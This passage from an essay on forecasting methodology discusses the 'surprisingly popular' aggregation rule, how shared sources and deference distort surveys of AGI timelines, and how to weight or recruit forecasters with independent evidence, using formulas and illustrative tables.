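Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art prices show how the rule corrects for shared information. Art professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, and each allows for this. When a work is worth $100,000, a typical professional prices it above $30,000 about 30% of the time, but a majority of the panel does so only 10% of the time. In effect, the rule lowers the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

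Its record on future events is weaker. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared it with majority votes and with the forecasts of FiveThirtyEight, a website that used statistical models. These are the shares of correct predictions:

| Events and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
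|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| The same games, best fifth on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| The same elections, best scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

The rule did slightly better than a majority vote among knowledgeable people, but the gains were only two to seven events each, which could easily be luck. In an earlier football study, it got 170 of 256 games right, slightly fewer than a majority vote did. Lee, Danileiko and Vi first reported 174, then found a coding error and corrected the figure in *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method”*.

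### Questions that resolve decades later

All these tests used questions whose answers were already known or arrived within days. Nobody has validated either method on questions that take decades to resolve.

The rule may work less well on forecasts than on facts. It works by finding the people who know the answer, such as those who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive. An engineer at an AI company may have private knowledge of what today's systems can do, but not of future events that will affect the date. Prelec and colleagues accept that their rule can at best find the answer that fits the available evidence, and suggest wording questions to ask for that answer, such as "Given current evidence, is it more likely than not that AGI will arrive by 2035?" This makes the question fairer, but waiting until 2035 would no longer settle whether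 the answer was right.

A published community median creates a different problem, because forecasters may repeat it instead of working out what the others will say. Suppose the crowd that averaged 2039 is a panel of researchers, and they all guess that the panel's average will be 2031 because they have seen the Metaculus median. The minimal pivot then gives 2047 and the neutral pivot 2055, both overshooting 2045. If the panel has instead seen its own average from a previous round and everyone repeats it, the gap between the actual and guessed averages disappears and neither pivot corrects anything, although everyone still relies on the report. Surveyors could reduce the problem by asking about a clearly described group and collecting the guesses before publishing any results.

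Paying forecasters for accuracy is also difficult, because surveyors can reward accurate guesses about the group as soon as the survey closes but can't score the AGI dates for years. The same delay rules out the scheme in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem* (Peker, 2022), which pays people for the accuracy of the crowd's average instead of the accuracy of their own estimates. In coin experiments, the scheme led better-informed participants to give their private evidence more weight than they otherwise would.

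### What a survey could ask about sources

A more direct approach is to ask forecasters what they based their forecasts on. Dietrich gives a formal reason for asking about more than the forecast itself. To pool people's private evidence efficiently, the analyst needs to know what they believed beforehand as well as their final opinions.

A timelines survey could add three questions:

- Which models, data and people does your forecast rest on, and roughly how much weight does each have?
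- If a named report were withdrawn, what would your date be?
- What was your date before you discussed it with anyone or saw other forecasts?

The question about a withdrawn report gives a figure for λ, the weight on an anchor. Suppose a forecaster says 2034 but would say 2040 without the report, and the report's date is 2030. The report then moves the forecast six of the ten years from 2040 to 2030, so λ is 0.6. This method fails if the report's date is the one the forecaster would have given anyway, because withdrawing the report then changes nothing, however much the forecaster relies on it. It would be better to ask those forecasters how far they would move if the report's date had been ten years later. If they answer six years, λ is again 0.6.

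The answers fill a table of shared sources. Here is an invented one for four forecasters:

| Forecaster | METR's time horizons | Biological anchors | Own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| D | 0% | 60% | 40% |

The general formula that Broomell and Budescu give for two judges who weight the same cues differently can turn this into error correlations, with the sources' errors taking the place of the cues. If the sources' errors are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between forecasters i and j is

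ρᵢⱼ = Σwᵢwⱼ / √(Σwᵢ² × Σwⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all the sources, and everyone's own research counts as a separate source. For A and B, this is 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. It is 0.43 between C and each of the others, and zero between D and either A or B. The average over the six pairs is 0.33, so the four forecasts are worth about two independent ones.

The table also shows that METR's series is the source that most needs checking. It has 37.5% of the weight in the group's average, so if it makes dates eight years too early, the average is three years too early.

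This ρ is probably too low, because people's "own research" usually draws partly on other people's work. If the errors in the four people's research have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average ρ rises to 0.50 and the effective number falls to 1.6.

### Separating one's own view from other people's

In 2022 Sam Clarke suspected that people were treating one another's AI timelines as independent, when most of what anyone knew might come from the same ten or so people. Clarke proposed that anyone who states a timeline should say whom they are deferring to and how, and that anyone who asks for one should also ask how the person arrived at it. In one of Clarke's sample answers, someone spent half an hour putting their own numbers into the biological anchors model and got 2030. In another, someone adopts Cotra's date because she seems to have thought about it most.

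The second person is easy to enter in the table, with 100% under Cotra. The first is harder because they chose the numbers but took the model's structure from the report, so the survey would have to ask which inputs they changed. The rankings from the 2022 survey on deference aren't detailed enough to fill such a table.

People may also be unable to answer accurately. Rilling remarks that judges can't be expected to separate their private and public information perfectly. The coin experiments made this much easier than it is in real life, because participants saw the shared and private flips as separate samples. Someone who has followed AI for ten years may have absorbed an assumption from a colleague who had read it in a report, and would sincerely list it as their own view.

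Surveyors can rely less on introspection by asking factual questions, such as which reports a person has read, and by looking up forecasts the person recorded before a report appeared. They could also run an experiment that doesn't require people to remember or explain what influenced them. When a new report comes out, they could show it to a random half of a panel before asking everyone for forecasts. If the report's date is ten years earlier than the average forecast of those who weren't shown it, and those who were shown it give dates three years earlier on average, λ is about 0.3 for that report.

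Asking people for a forecast before they see other people's also avoids the problem of memory. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) describes experiments with Estimize, a website that collects forecasts of company earnings. Restricting what randomly chosen users could see made the combined forecast more accurate, and Estimize switched to blind forecasts in November 2015. An AGI survey could collect a blind forecast and then a second one after discussion, which would keep the benefits of talking.

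### Recruiting forecasters with separate evidence

A table of sources also shows what kind of forecaster the group lacks. Robin Hogarth's 1978 formula, which Broomell and Budescu reproduce, predicts how closely a group's average judgement will track the truth:

correlation of the average with the truth = √J × v / √(1 + (J − 1)r)

Here J is the number of forecasters, v is the average correlation between one forecaster's judgements and the truth, and r is the average correlation between two forecasters' judgements. Unlike ρ, r doesn't refer to errors.

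Suppose four forecasters each have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth and 0.7 with one another. Their average has a correlation of 0.68 with the truth. The group can add one of two people:

| Fifth forecaster | Correlation with the truth | Correlation with the other four | Correlation of the new average with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another like the first four | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.69 |
| A less accurate outsider | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.72 |

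The outsider is clearly less accurate alone than the other candidate but improves the group's average about six times as much. The outsider would remain the better choice until their correlation with the truth fell to 0.27. Some accuracy is still needed, because adding a person who guessed at random would lower the group's correlation with the truth from 0.68 to 0.66. Broomell and Budescu report that a later study confirmed the formula's main predictions even where some of its assumptions failed.

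In the invented table of sources, adding a less accurate forecaster with separate evidence can improve the average more than adding a more accurate one who shares the others' sources. If each source typically errs by ten years, forecaster A typically errs by 7.2 years and the average of the four forecasters by 4.8. Adding a fifth forecaster with A's mix of sources raises the average's typical error to 4.9 years, because METR's series gains weight. Adding someone with completely separate evidence instead lowers it to 4.3 years, even if that person typically errs by ten years.

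Such a person is hard to find for AGI, because someone who has ignored the AI systems and news that other forecasters follow may know too little to help. Short-term questions about AI could screen out the least competent candidates, but they would favour people who follow the same benchmarks as everyone else. A group could instead ask a capable forecaster to study a neglected source, such as the history of how earlier technologies spread, and to forecast a date before reading anyone else's forecast.
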